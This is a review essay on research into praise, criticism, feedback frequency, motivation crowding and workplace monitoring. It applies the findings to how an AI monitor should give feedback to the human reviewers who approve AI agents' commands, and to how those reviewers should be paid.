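In *Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism*, Kamins and Dweck (1999) tested feedback that describes people rather than comparing them as grades do. In the first of two experiments, 67 kindergarten children used dolls to act out four stories in which a child makes a mistake, such as stacking blocks in a messy pile. The teacher doll then criticised the person ("I'm very disappointed in you"), the outcome ("That's not the right way to do it") or the process ("Maybe you could think of another way to do it"). In a fifth story, the child builds a Lego house without windows, and the teacher only points this out.

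Kamins and Dweck scored persistence from 0 to 2, based on whether the children wanted to try again and whether they suggested a way to fix the house. Children who heard criticism of the process averaged 1.38, compared with 0.50 for those who heard criticism of the person. But the criticism of the person, "I'm very disappointed in you," was also harsher, which may explain some of the difference.

The second experiment avoided this problem by using praise. Another 64 children acted out successes and heard praise for the person ("You're really good at this"), the outcome or the process ("You must have tried really hard"). At that point, all three groups rated themselves and their work about equally well. After some mistakes, the children who had heard praise for the person rated their Lego house 2.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.5 for those who had heard praise for the process. They were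 also less likely to choose to return to a task that had gone wrong. Kamins and Dweck conclude that children who learn to judge themselves by their successes will also judge themselves by their failures.

They measured what five-year-olds said about a story, not how well the children performed. In experiments they cite by Mueller and Dweck, fifth graders worked on problems, and those praised for their intelligence persisted less and performed worse after a failure than those praised for their effort. Results from later experiments were mostly similar, with exceptions. Corpus and Lepper found the pattern only among girls in one group of nine- to eleven-year-olds, while preschoolers benefited from any kind of praise.

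Kamins and Dweck also describe Butler's earlier experiment, from 1987, which included praise. Comments on how children had worked produced more interest and better performance than other forms of praise, such as evaluating the result. An AI monitor that opens every message with "You're an excellent reviewer" to soften the bad news may therefore do harm. The harm would be easy to miss because it appears only after a later mistake.

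### Praise and criticism in vigilant work

Van Dijk and Kluger tested whether the type of task determines which works better, positive or negative feedback. They drew on regulatory focus theory, which distinguishes a focus on achieving gains from a focus on preventing losses. Positive feedback suits a focus on gains because it shows that effort is working, while negative feedback suits a focus on preventing losses because it shows that danger remains.

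The conference paper *Does task type moderate the effect of feedback sign on motivation* presented this work before it was published in 2011. The researchers first checked which tasks put people in which frame of mind. In one study, people on tasks that needed vigilance and attention to detail reported a bigger gain in motivation after negative feedback than after positive feedback, while people on creative tasks showed the opposite pattern. A second study found the same for performance.

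On this evidence, a monitor shouldn't hide a reviewer's mistakes to keep their spirits up. This doesn't mean harsher messages are better, because Van Dijk and Kluger varied whether feedback was positive or negative, not how harsh it was, and negative feedback can still be about the script rather than the reviewer. Oversight also takes some creativity as well as vigilance. A reviewer who tries to imagine how a harmless-looking script could go wrong might do it less well after repeated criticism.

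Reporting only mistakes has another drawback. *Comparing the effects of positive and negative feedback in information-integration category learning* (2017) describes an experiment by Ashby and O'Brien on categories that people can learn only by combining several features. People who did not get feedback on every trial learned these categories only when they were told about both their correct and their incorrect answers. A monitor that reports only missed dangers leaves out the harmless scripts that the reviewer was right to approve, which the reviewer also has to learn to recognize.

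### Why "right" and "wrong" teach so little

Feedback on a script might consist only of the word "wrong". Psychologists have studied how much people learn from such feedback using multiple-cue probability learning, in which participants predict an outcome over many cases from several cues, each loosely related to it. Reviewing scripts has the same structure, with cues such as the script's source, what it touches and whether someone has tested it.

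Suppose 30% of deletion scripts that select records by account age do damage, compared with 10% of other deletion scripts. If the damage is serious, the reviewer should block the age-based scripts. But 70% of the age-based scripts the reviewer approves will do no damage, and a monitor that reports only outcomes will tell the reviewer that those approvals were right. Even a reviewer with a perfect memory would need about 60 outcomes for each kind of script to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. *Learning From Feedback* notes that researchers have long recognised outcome feedback as ambiguous and even misleading.

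The lens model equation shows what an outcome leaves unclear. In a simplified form, which ignores patterns that a weighted sum of the cues can't capture, it is:

achievement = G × Re × Rs

Achievement is the correlation between a person's judgments and the outcomes. Re is how well the best weighting of the cues predicts the outcomes, and G is how closely the person's own weighting matches the best one. Rs is how consistently the person applies their weighting, which researchers estimate from how well the cues account for the person's judgments (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021). With values of 0.9 for G, 0.8 for Re and 0.7 for Rs, achievement is about 0.50. The errors come partly from bad weights, partly from inconsistency and partly from luck, and telling a reviewer only that a judgment was wrong doesn't distinguish these causes. A reviewer who changes their approach after every unlucky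 outcome will become less consistent, which lowers achievement further.

Because achievement is a correlation, it doesn't rise just because someone becomes more suspicious of everything. These experiments therefore come closer to measuring sensitivity than most trials on health professionals.

The main alternative is cognitive feedback, which concerns the reasons for success or failure. It has three parts:

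- task information, which describes how the cues relate to the outcome
- cognitive information, which describes how the person has been using the cues
- functional validity information, which describes how the person's judgments relate to the task

A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor suggested that only task information was responsible for the gains. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) tested this. In the study, 133 students predicted how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, they received one of four combinations of these parts or no feedback, and repeated the task. All the groups that received task information did better than the group without feedback. Students who learned only about their own use of the cues did no better, and adding this to task information brought no further gain.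 Yet the groups found their feedback equally helpful, which is another reason not to judge an AI monitor by asking reviewers whether they like it.

Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, got the same result with 323 students. It made little difference whether the feedback came as numbers or graphs, or whether it was standard or expanded. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth analysed 259 task environments from 78 papers and also concluded that information about the task is the most effective kind of feedback.

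Doherty and colleagues nonetheless call feedback on a person's own judgment policy much more effective than outcome feedback. Both claims can be true, because Balzer and colleagues compared policy feedback with no feedback, and outcome feedback may be no better than none. Policy feedback may also help when combined with task information. In an experiment where people judged strangers' incomes, it did little alone, but the two together gave the best results. Task information improved accuracy in that experiment mainly by making people more consistent.

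Outcome feedback has problems besides noise. Adelman (1981) found that when the subject matter gave no hint of how the cues related to the outcome, cognitive feedback beat outcome feedback even if the cues predicted the outcome perfectly. When there are several cues, a single outcome doesn't show which of them mattered. Names like "delete" give reviewers some hints, so they may learn more from outcomes than Adelman's participants did.

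Adding information to feedback can also make judgment worse. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, 972 people each made 300 predictions from simple two-valued cues. No type of added feedback improved their performance, and every type except the percentage correct made it worse. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) offers an explanation based on three further experiments, in which extra feedback helped on such tasks when it let people work out whether each cue's presence made the outcome more or less likely. Summary statistics that leave this out may just give people more to think about.

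An AI monitor could supply good task information because it can read every reviewer's logs. No single reviewer sees 60 failures of one kind of script, but the monitor can count them across the organisation and report the rate.

### Frequency, delay and withdrawal

The monitor's designers also have to decide how often it should report. Research on physical skills long suggested that more feedback was better. In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter pointed out that nearly all of these experiments had measured people only while the feedback continued. In the few that tested people days later without feedback, those who had practised with less of it did worse during practice but better on the test. This led to the guidance hypothesis. As Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite summarise it in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, feedback helps when people use it to reduce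 their errors and harms when they rely on it.

Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, followed this up for the US Army. Soldiers get plenty of feedback on a shooting range, but on a battlefield smoke or dust may hide whether they hit anything. In one experiment, 72 students practised moving a slide along a track in exactly one second. They saw their times after every attempt, or in a summary after 5, 10 or 15 attempts. During practice, the average bias was 22 milliseconds for students who saw each time at once and 52 for those who waited for 15. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the groups did not differ reliably. Two days later the order had reversed, and students who had received immediate feedback were off by about 51 milliseconds, twice as much as those who had received the longest summaries. (One sentence of the report swaps these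 two groups, but the rest of its text is clear about the direction.)

That is a striking result from 18 students per group. But in Schmidt and Shapiro's other test, where 48 students did the same kind of task with feedback on either every attempt or every third one, the difference after two days could have been due to chance.

Later work has not supported the general claim. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants. It found no significant effect of less frequent feedback at any point and no sign of a reversal, though the studies were far too small to detect one reliably. A preregistered analysis of 37 studies, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, put the benefit of less frequent feedback at 0.06 standard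 deviations soon after practice and 0.21 on a delayed test. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). A modest reversal could still exist, but textbooks have treated it as much better established than it is.

So these grounds alone don't justify rationing an AI monitor's messages. Dependence is still a concern, partly because it could arise even if the guidance hypothesis is false. Students moving a slide aimed for the same time on every attempt, so they could use each report to adjust the next one. A report on one script is little help with the next unless the two are similar. A reviewer is more likely to become dependent by starting to assume that the monitor will catch whatever they miss. The movement experiments didn't test this, because their participants had nobody else to catch their errors.

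An evaluator who turns the messages off should test reviewers days later as well as minutes later, since Schmidt and Shapiro's groups looked alike at ten minutes. The evaluator also needs a comparison group without messages, or a general decline will look like dependence on the messages.

Schmidt and Shapiro suspected that constant feedback had kept students from learning to notice their own errors. Hogan and Yanowitz had found that people who estimated their own error before each feedback report stayed accurate when the reports stopped, while others got worse. When Schmidt and Shapiro tried a similar procedure with 64 students, it made no reliable difference ten minutes after practice. A monitor could encourage reviewers to notice their own errors by asking how sure they are before it reveals the answer. This would be easy to try, but there is little evidence for it.

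### Three messages about one script

An hour after the reviewer approves the clean-up script, the monitor could send any of these:

- **Missed evidence:** "The script you approved deleted 2,300 active customers. Line 14 selects records by the age of the account, whether or not the customer still uses it. About 30% of scripts that do this destroy live data, compared with 10% of other deletion scripts."
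- **Score with rank:** "You judged 91% of this week's actions correctly. You rank 14th of 18 reviewers."
- **Verdict on competence:** "You are not careful enough for this work."

Any prediction about overseers extrapolates from these experiments, because none of them followed people who review similar cases for months and whose jobs depend on it. A professional may be less upset than a five-year-old by the same remark, or more upset because it threatens their career.

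The missed-evidence message should improve sensitivity the most. It gives a cue, the direction the cue points and the rate. This kind of task information improved judgment in the experiments by Balzer and colleagues. The message also doesn't comment on the reviewer's character. The gain may not extend beyond scripts like this one, and the monitor would need to send matching messages about harmless scripts to keep the reviewer from blocking every deletion.

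The score contains no information about what to look for, so it shouldn't improve sensitivity directly. It could increase effort for a while, since a low rank is bad news and the work needs vigilance. Corpus, Ogle and Love-Geiger (2006) note that comparison with others can also inform people about their ability and clarify the standard. But where one action in ten is bad, someone who approved everything unread would score 90%, so this reviewer could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a score of 91%.

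The verdict on competence looks worst. Kamins and Dweck's results suggest that it would make the reviewer less inclined to persist after the next mistake, and a flattering verdict would carry a similar risk. A verdict on competence also gives the reviewer no information to use on another script.

A real product would probably combine the messages, with the score at the top of a dashboard and the explanation underneath. If reviewers respond as Butler's pupils did, they would remember the score but not the explanation.

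## Experiments on pay, monitoring and the will to do the job well

If a manager also receives the reviewer's weekly score (91% correct, 14th of 18) and uses it to set bonuses, the reviewer has a new reason to read scripts carefully. But the bonus may weaken the reasons they already had, such as interest in the work, professional pride or concern for the customers whose records could be harmed. Economists call it motivation crowding when rewards, penalties or surveillance weaken intrinsic motivation. The reviewer's effort will rise or fall depending on whether the bonus adds more motivation than it removes.

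Oversight is more vulnerable to this than jobs with a visible product. A manager can count approvals but can't see whether the reviewer read the script or clicked past it, so much of the review's quality depends on what the reviewer is willing to do unobserved.

### How feedback turns into control

Ryan and Deci's side of the dispute with Butler rests on cognitive evaluation theory, which they developed from the 1970s onwards. Under this theory, people stay interested in a task when they feel competent at it and feel they are doing it by choice. An event is informational when people learn from it how well they are doing, and controlling when they experience it as pressure to behave in a certain way. Most events are partly both, and the effect on interest depends on which aspect stands out. A report that the reviewer missed line 14 is mainly informational. If three such reports lead to a formal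 warning, the reviewer may care more about the number of reports than about what they missed.

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming any need for autonomy. In their model, people draw conclusions from the fact that someone thought a reward was necessary. Applied to the reviewer, the logic runs as follows:

1. The organisation knows something the reviewer doesn't, such as how tedious the queue becomes after a month or how capable the reviewer is.
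2. The reviewer has only a rough impression of this from their own experience.
3. An organisation that knows the work is tedious, or doubts the reviewer, has more reason to offer a bonus or carry out checks.
4. The reviewer understands this, so a bonus is bad news about the work or about the organisation's opinion of them.
5. The bonus still increases effort while it lasts, since otherwise the organisation would not pay it.
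6. When the bonus ends, the bad news remains, and effort falls below its original level.

Suppose the reviewer values a job done properly at 5 and puts the trouble of reading carefully at 4, so they read carefully. The organisation then offers a bonus of 2, which convinces them that the trouble will be 6. They keep reading carefully, because 5 plus 2 is more than 6. If the organisation withdraws the bonus, they stop, because they still expect the trouble to be 6 and value the job at only 5.

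The two accounts differ on what an organisation should avoid. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, reviewers learn little about themselves from a bonus that every reviewer in the industry receives, and those who have done the job for years already know how tedious it is. Under cognitive evaluation theory, even a universal bonus can feel controlling, including to experienced reviewers.

### The dispute over rewards

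Psychologists usually test for crowding by watching what people do when nobody is paying them. In an early experiment by Deci, students worked on puzzles over three sessions, and one group received a dollar for each puzzle they solved in the second session. During a break in each session, the experimenter left the room and observed whether the students kept working on the puzzles or read magazines. The time spent on puzzles during these breaks is called free-choice behaviour.

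Cameron and Pierce (*Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, 1994) pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, 1999) pooled 128 and concluded that tangible rewards, such as money or prizes, substantially reduce it.

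The two reviews differ less in their numbers than in their conclusions. Cameron and Pierce found that tangible rewards reduced free-choice behaviour by 0.22 standard deviations, while Deci and colleagues found a reduction of 0.34. Both found that praise increased it, by 0.38 and 0.33 respectively. Cameron and Pierce's overall result was reassuring because it averaged praise with tangible rewards. They described the remaining harm as minimal and limited to expected rewards that people received just for doing the task.

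Deci and colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had also mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, which hides the harm because a reward can't reduce interest that was never there. Cameron, Banko and Pierce answered in 2001 with a larger analysis, in which rewards increased motivation on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, tangible rewards still reduced free-choice behaviour when they were expected and only loosely tied to performance. By then, the two sides agreed that some rewards reduce interest in some interesting tasks, and disagreed mostly about how often this happens outside a laboratory.

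A less prominent result from Deci and colleagues is more relevant to a ranked bonus. People whose reward depended on their performance, and who received less than the maximum, showed a drop of 0.88 compared with people who received neither a reward nor feedback. This figure comes from only a handful of studies, and the money may not be responsible for the drop, because people also learn from a reduced reward that they performed less well. But under a monthly ranked bonus, most reviewers would receive both the reduced reward and the bad news about their performance.

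Free-choice behaviour is an imperfect guide to performance at work, where pay usually continues. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) is a meta-analysis of performance itself, across 183 samples from schools, workplaces and laboratories. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not people also had incentives. It correlated more strongly with the quality of work (0.35) than with its quantity (0.26), while incentives predicted quantity better than intrinsic motivation did.

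For a reviewer, quantity is the number of prompts they clear, and quality is how well they tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. These results suggest that a bonus is better suited to getting reviewers through the queue than to improving their judgment. However, most of the data were correlational, and people may enjoy work more because they are good at it.

### Small payments, fines and minimum requirements

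Economists have tested crowding by changing the size of the payment. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, gave 160 Israeli students a fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who received only the fee got 28.4 right on average. Those who also received a tenth of a shekel (a few US cents) for each correct answer averaged only 23.1. With one shekel per correct answer, the average rose to 34.7, and three shekels brought no further gain (34.1).

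In a second experiment, high-school students collected for charity door to door in pairs. Unpaid pairs collected the most, 239 shekels on average. Pairs offered a payment equal to 10% of their collection averaged 219, and those offered 1% averaged 154.

Their *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reports what happened when six Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled compared with centres that had no fine, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt bad about imposing on the teachers until the fine made lateness something they could buy. Deducting a few dollars from a reviewer's pay for each dangerous command they approve might likewise turn a serious lapse into a minor expense.

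Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested control without any bonus or fine in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. Participants acting as workers held 120 points and decided how many to give to an employer, who received two points for each one given. Before the worker decided, the employer could either impose a minimum or leave the amount entirely to the worker. If workers were purely selfish, they would give nothing without a minimum, so any minimum would help the employer.

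| Minimum the employer could impose | Average given with the minimum | Average given without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

The low minimum cut the average gift by half. Many who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom, which supports both accounts of crowding. Workers gave more when the experimenters built a minimum into the rules than when an employer imposed one. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's account better, because workers cannot infer an employer's opinion of them from a minimum the employer did not choose.

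Later experiments found a smaller effect. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the low and medium conditions four times with 476 students. Many workers again responded to control by giving less, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the gain from forcing selfish workers to give something. *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2008) used a real task instead of points. Monitoring generally increased effort. It crowded out workers' own motivation only above a certain intensity, and this partly depended on a personal link between monitor and worker.

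An AI monitor could have an advantage here if reviewers regard its checks as part of the system, like Falk and Kosfeld's built-in minimum. It would lose this advantage if a manager assigned closer monitoring to particular people. A reviewer who learns that the monitor checks all of their approvals, but only a tenth of a colleague's, will probably conclude that the manager trusts the colleague more.

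### What electronic monitoring does to employees

Employees have much longer relationships with their employers than students have with experimenters. Many already work under electronic monitoring, such as software that logs keystrokes or systems that record calls. Two meta-analyses have pooled studies of its effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples, and *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70. The table shows the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a d of about 0.2 when monitored and unmonitored groups are the same size.

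| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues (2020) | Siegel and colleagues (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance, all measures | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | – | 0.09 |

Monitoring was associated with more stress in both analyses, and with no reliable change in overall performance. The 2020 analysis found a small gain (0.11) on the narrower measure of task performance. But its published version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), included more samples and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Siegel and colleagues also analyzed the quality and quantity of work separately, and the average was −0.01 for each.

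The link between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour could be a form of crowding out, in which employees who feel distrusted respond by doing less. But most of the studies outside laboratories were not randomised experiments, so the link may also arise because employers monitor more closely where people already shirk.

Some monitoring systems could also be useful even if the average effect is near zero. An earlier meta-analysis, Carroll (2006), treated monitoring as a form of feedback and found a positive correlation with performance. In one of two field studies in *The Invisible Eye?*, employees who were assessed electronically more often had better call quality. Frequent assessment may have helped them, or well-run call centres may assess their staff more often.

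### Monitoring to develop people and monitoring to punish them

An organisation can use the same log of a reviewer's decisions to coach them or to decide whom to dismiss. The theories predict very different reactions to these uses, but there is little evidence on monitoring used for coaching. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring to appraise performance or prevent losses, which often leads to rewards or punishments, was associated with worse attitudes to work (−0.20). The average association with attitudes was positive for monitoring meant to develop employees (0.20), but it came from three samples and was too imprecise to rule out harm. None of the developmental studies in their analysis measured stress, and only two measured performance.

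Siegel and colleagues planned to compare the two purposes of monitoring for their links to satisfaction and stress, but found too few studies of developmental monitoring. In the two developmental samples that measured performance, its average correlation with monitoring was zero. *Workplace Surveillance*, a summary by the business-ethics organisation Ethical Systems, states that monitoring harms job satisfaction more when employers use it for punishment. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that coaching through a monitor avoids the stress or improves the work.

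One exploratory result from Siegel and colleagues looks alarming for AI monitors. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave employees feedback and −0.02 when it did not. The correlations with job satisfaction were −0.31 and −0.10. Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees may not find such feedback helpful, since seeing how much work they have done does little to show them how to do it better.

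A simpler explanation is that the samples came from different settings. All those without feedback came from laboratories, where participants had nothing at stake and might spend five minutes putting pegs in a box. All but one of those with feedback came from workplaces. Workplace studies found more stress from monitoring in general (0.16, against zero in laboratories), so the comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of having a job to lose. There were also only four samples with feedback for stress and two for satisfaction.

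How an organisation monitors is easier to study than why it does so, because researchers can compare two monitored groups directly. In Ravid and colleagues' analysis, employees who had more control over the monitoring considered it fairer (0.26), and those who knew more about it were more satisfied (0.38). More invasive monitoring was associated with worse performance (−0.22), though only six samples contributed. In *The power of precision*, Deng, Lu and colleagues surveyed employees over time and linked algorithmic monitoring to greater perceived fairness and, through it, to well-being, especially when employees understood how the algorithm works. These results suggest letting reviewers see what the monitor records and choose when to go through its findings, but they concern attitudes much more than the quality of judgment.

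Overseers also differ from the people in these studies, who were mostly call-centre staff, clerical workers and students. A call-centre operator takes a call every few minutes that a supervisor can listen to, whereas the value of an overseer's attention can be seen only when something dangerous comes up for review.

### Why vigilance costs more as the AI improves

Because dangerous commands are rare, paying reviewers to check for them creates a separate problem, even if pay never weakens their own motivation. Bastani and Cachon (2025) call it the human-AI contracting paradox. Checking is tiring and the organisation can't observe it, so it pays for correct results instead. When the AI is nearly always right, the results are nearly always correct whether or not anyone checked. The reviewer therefore gains little by checking, so the organisation has to offer a larger reward.

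Suppose careful reading takes effort that the reviewer values at $0.40 per action, and catches 80% of the agent's errors. A reviewer who doesn't read approves everything and catches none. The organisation pays a reward for every action the reviewer handled correctly. Reading raises the chance of the reward by 0.8 × the agent's error rate, so the reward must be at least $0.40 ÷ (0.8 × error rate) to make reading worthwhile.

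| Agent's error rate | Reward needed per correct action | Total pay for 1,000 actions | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $5 | $4,900 | 80 |
| 1% | $50 | $49,900 | 8 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499,900 | about 1 |

The reviewer's effort costs only $400 per thousand actions in every row. The rest of the money pays for actions the agent got right without help.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version. If the reward is proportional to accuracy, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. They also show that any other payment rule based only on accuracy, including random spot checks, bonuses for exceeding a threshold and comparisons between reviewers, requires pay that grows without limit as p approaches zero, though possibly more slowly.

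*When better AI makes oversight harder*, a Wharton summary of research by the school's own Bastani and Cachon, lists what an organisation might rationally do instead: delay adopting the AI, let it work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The last option fits an experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which recruiters given better algorithmic recommendations put in less effort and assessed applications less accurately. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise found that people checking facts put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

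The proof covers only payments for correct results, so it doesn't rule out paying a bounty for each error the reviewer catches. At an error rate of 1%, a $50 bounty would motivate the reviewer just as well and cost about $400 per thousand actions, because the reviewer would collect it only eight times. But at 0.1% the bounty would have to be $500, and the reviewer would wait more than a thousand actions for each one, which would give few people a convincing reason to concentrate on the next script.

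### Paying for seeded items

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for each seeded error they catch, so that the incentive doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. If 2% of the actions in the example are seeded, a bonus of $25 is enough. The reviewer catches 16 of the 20 seeded errors in every thousand actions, which costs $400 in bonuses whether the AI errs once in ten actions or once in a million. The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise the seeded errors, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes the AI has made.

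Their model assumes that a person who catches an error also knows the right answer, so false alarms never occur. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who only has to block an action could collect the bonus on all 20 seeded items, $500 in total, by blocking everything unread. The scheme would reward reviewers for shifting their criterion without improving their sensitivity.

Seeding harmless actions as well would fix this. If the organisation adds 20 harmless actions and pays $25 for each correct decision on either kind, blocking everything and approving everything each earn $500. A reviewer who reads carefully, catches 80% of the bad actions and approves all the harmless ones earns $900, and the extra $400 exactly covers the trouble of reading.

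Nobody has yet shown that Yin and colleagues' scheme works on real reviewers. They tested it on survey and protein data, with simulated workers who respond to money exactly as their model assumes. An organisation could also reward checks it can observe, such as opening the file or tracing what a command will delete, but reviewers could learn to open every file without reading it.

Making each check easier would also help. Cachon argues in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that speeds up inspection improves results. In the example, halving the effort of reading halves the required pay at every error rate. Task-focused feedback could make checks easier, because a reviewer who has learned that age-based deletions are the risky ones needs less effort to find the next one. An AI monitor may therefore do more to encourage careful checking by teaching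 reviewers what to look for than by scoring their work.

### Would overseers lose the will to do the job?

Bastani and Cachon treat reviewers as people who weigh money against trouble. Many overseers also care about preventing harm, but this solves only part of the problem. If a reviewer values catching an error at $20, reading each action is worth $1.60 to them when the agent errs 10% of the time, well above the $0.40 of trouble. At an error rate of 1%, reading is worth only $0.16, so concern for the outcome is no longer enough on its own to keep them reading.

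Some people read every script because they think doing the job properly requires it, whatever they expect to find, and this motive doesn't shrink in the same way. As agents improve, catches become rare and financial incentives become expensive, so oversight will depend more on this conscientiousness and a manager would want to avoid damaging it.

The damage would probably be modest in most cases. Overseers already receive a salary, so a bonus doesn't turn unpaid help into paid work, as it did for the students collecting for charity. Much of the work is also monotonous, and in the experiments motivation suffered mainly on interesting tasks. But someone can find a task boring and still believe in it, and puzzle experiments are weak evidence about that kind of motivation.

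*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment at a telephone fund-raising company whose staff could increase their pay by reporting false pledges. When the company appeared to catch fewer false reports, some employees cheated more, particularly those who thought the company treated them badly, but many did not change their behaviour. An organisation that never checked its overseers would be relying on all of them to be like the employees who did not change.

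In *No Margin, No Mission?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) offered different rewards to hairdressers in Zambia recruited to sell condoms for a public health organisation. The rewards worked better on the hairdressers who cared most about helping others, rather than demotivating them. The most effective reward, ahead of money, was a public display of each hairdresser's contribution, with a star for each sale.

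So a monitor's checks probably won't make a well-paid overseer who believes in the work stop caring about it. The overseer is more likely to neglect work that the score leaves out, which is the tunnel vision Ivers and Foy describe among clinicians. A reviewer might stop warning colleagues about a strange pattern across several scripts, or stop investigating a command that is probably harmless, because neither raises their score. Siegel and colleagues mention evidence of the same tendency among monitored employees. Seeded items would not detect this neglect, since a reviewer could do well on all of them and still skip the unscored work.

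Crowding is most likely when an organisation combines a small payment with close checks on selected individuals. The payment is too small to motivate anyone, and the reviewer can easily read the checks as distrust. An organisation that wants consequences for poor oversight could avoid much of this risk by giving everyone the same seeded test, basing any bonus on that test alone, and showing the monitor's comments on everyday decisions only to the reviewer.

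## Experiments in which an AI evaluates the worker

Most of the feedback described so far came from teachers, experimenters, managers or simple programs. Feedback from an AI may contain better information, because the AI notices mistakes that a person would miss. People may also react differently to the same message if they know an AI wrote it. And people who expect an AI to judge their work may work differently even before they receive any feedback. The reviewer who approved the clean-up script could therefore learn more from an AI monitor than from a manager, but could also dismiss its message because it came from a machine, or read the next script less carefully because only a machine will check the review.

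### Better information from the same phone calls

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment at a large financial company in Asia. The 265 participants were new employees, aged 18 to 22, who phoned borrowers to collect overdue payments. For a month, each made 100 calls a day, and either an AI system or an experienced manager assessed five of them. The next day, the employee received an email that highlighted each mistake, such as vague information or an insult, and suggested better wording.

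The company also randomised what the email said about its author. About half of the employees who received the AI's feedback believed a manager had written it, and about half of those who received a manager's feedback believed the AI had. The table shows how much the average employee collected per day, in local currency.

| Who assessed the calls | Email named the AI | Email named a manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
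| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees collected 12.9% more money on average when the feedback actually came from the AI, whichever author the email named. The AI found about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for managers reviewing the same number of calls, and it suggested more corrections for each mistake. About 16 of the mistakes that the AI flagged in the first week had disappeared by the fourth, compared with about 6 of those that managers flagged. This last comparison favours the AI because it flagged more mistakes to begin with, but the comparison of money collected doesn't have that bias.

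This experiment predates large language models. The system transcribed each call and compared it with examples of good practice, and in a pilot it was wrong about fewer than 1% of mistakes. This method suited debt collection because the company already knew what a good call sounded like. A language model could explain mistakes in work that has no such examples, but it might also be wrong more often. The experiment shows that a machine can find more mistakes than a busy manager and that people can learn from them, but not how large the gain from a present-day monitor would be.

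The experiment also had no group without feedback. Overseers seldom hear from anyone about their past judgments, so a monitor would usually give them feedback where they had none, rather than replace a manager's daily email.

### Knowing that an AI wrote the feedback

Employees who believed the AI had written their feedback collected 5.4% less than those who believed a manager had. They trusted the feedback less and worried more that AI would replace them. Even so, employees who knowingly received the AI's feedback collected 6.9% more than those who knowingly received a manager's feedback.

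The survey results also suggest that people noticed good feedback whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Telling people that the feedback came from an AI lowered their trust in its quality by 0.8 points, but feedback that actually came from the AI raised trust by 4.7 points on the same scale. Tong and colleagues emphasise the fall in trust and describe it as a psychological bias against algorithms. The larger effect is more encouraging for the use of AI monitors, because it suggests that people can trust AI feedback when it is useful.

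The label did the most harm to newcomers. Employees had been at the company for one to seven months. Naming the AI cost about 800 a day among those with three months or less, and had no reliable effect among the rest. Tong and colleagues suggest that established employees have more contacts and feel safer, since agents with six months' experience already coach new ones. They caution that employees who stay in a job with high turnover may also differ from newcomers in other ways. A difference of a few months in a call centre is a weak basis for predicting how overseers with years of experience would react.

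Based on this result, the researchers suggest that companies could give AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to novices. Judging by their own figures, this seems likely to leave novices worse off. The AI's feedback was worth about 1,400 a day on average, so unless novices benefited much less than others, they would lose more by giving up the better information than they would gain from a label they prefer. The researchers also suggest that managers pass on what the AI has found, which would preserve the better information.

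The 5.4% also combines the effect of knowing that the AI wrote the last message with the effect of expecting it to judge the next calls. Both applied to employees who saw the AI named, because they received an email every day.

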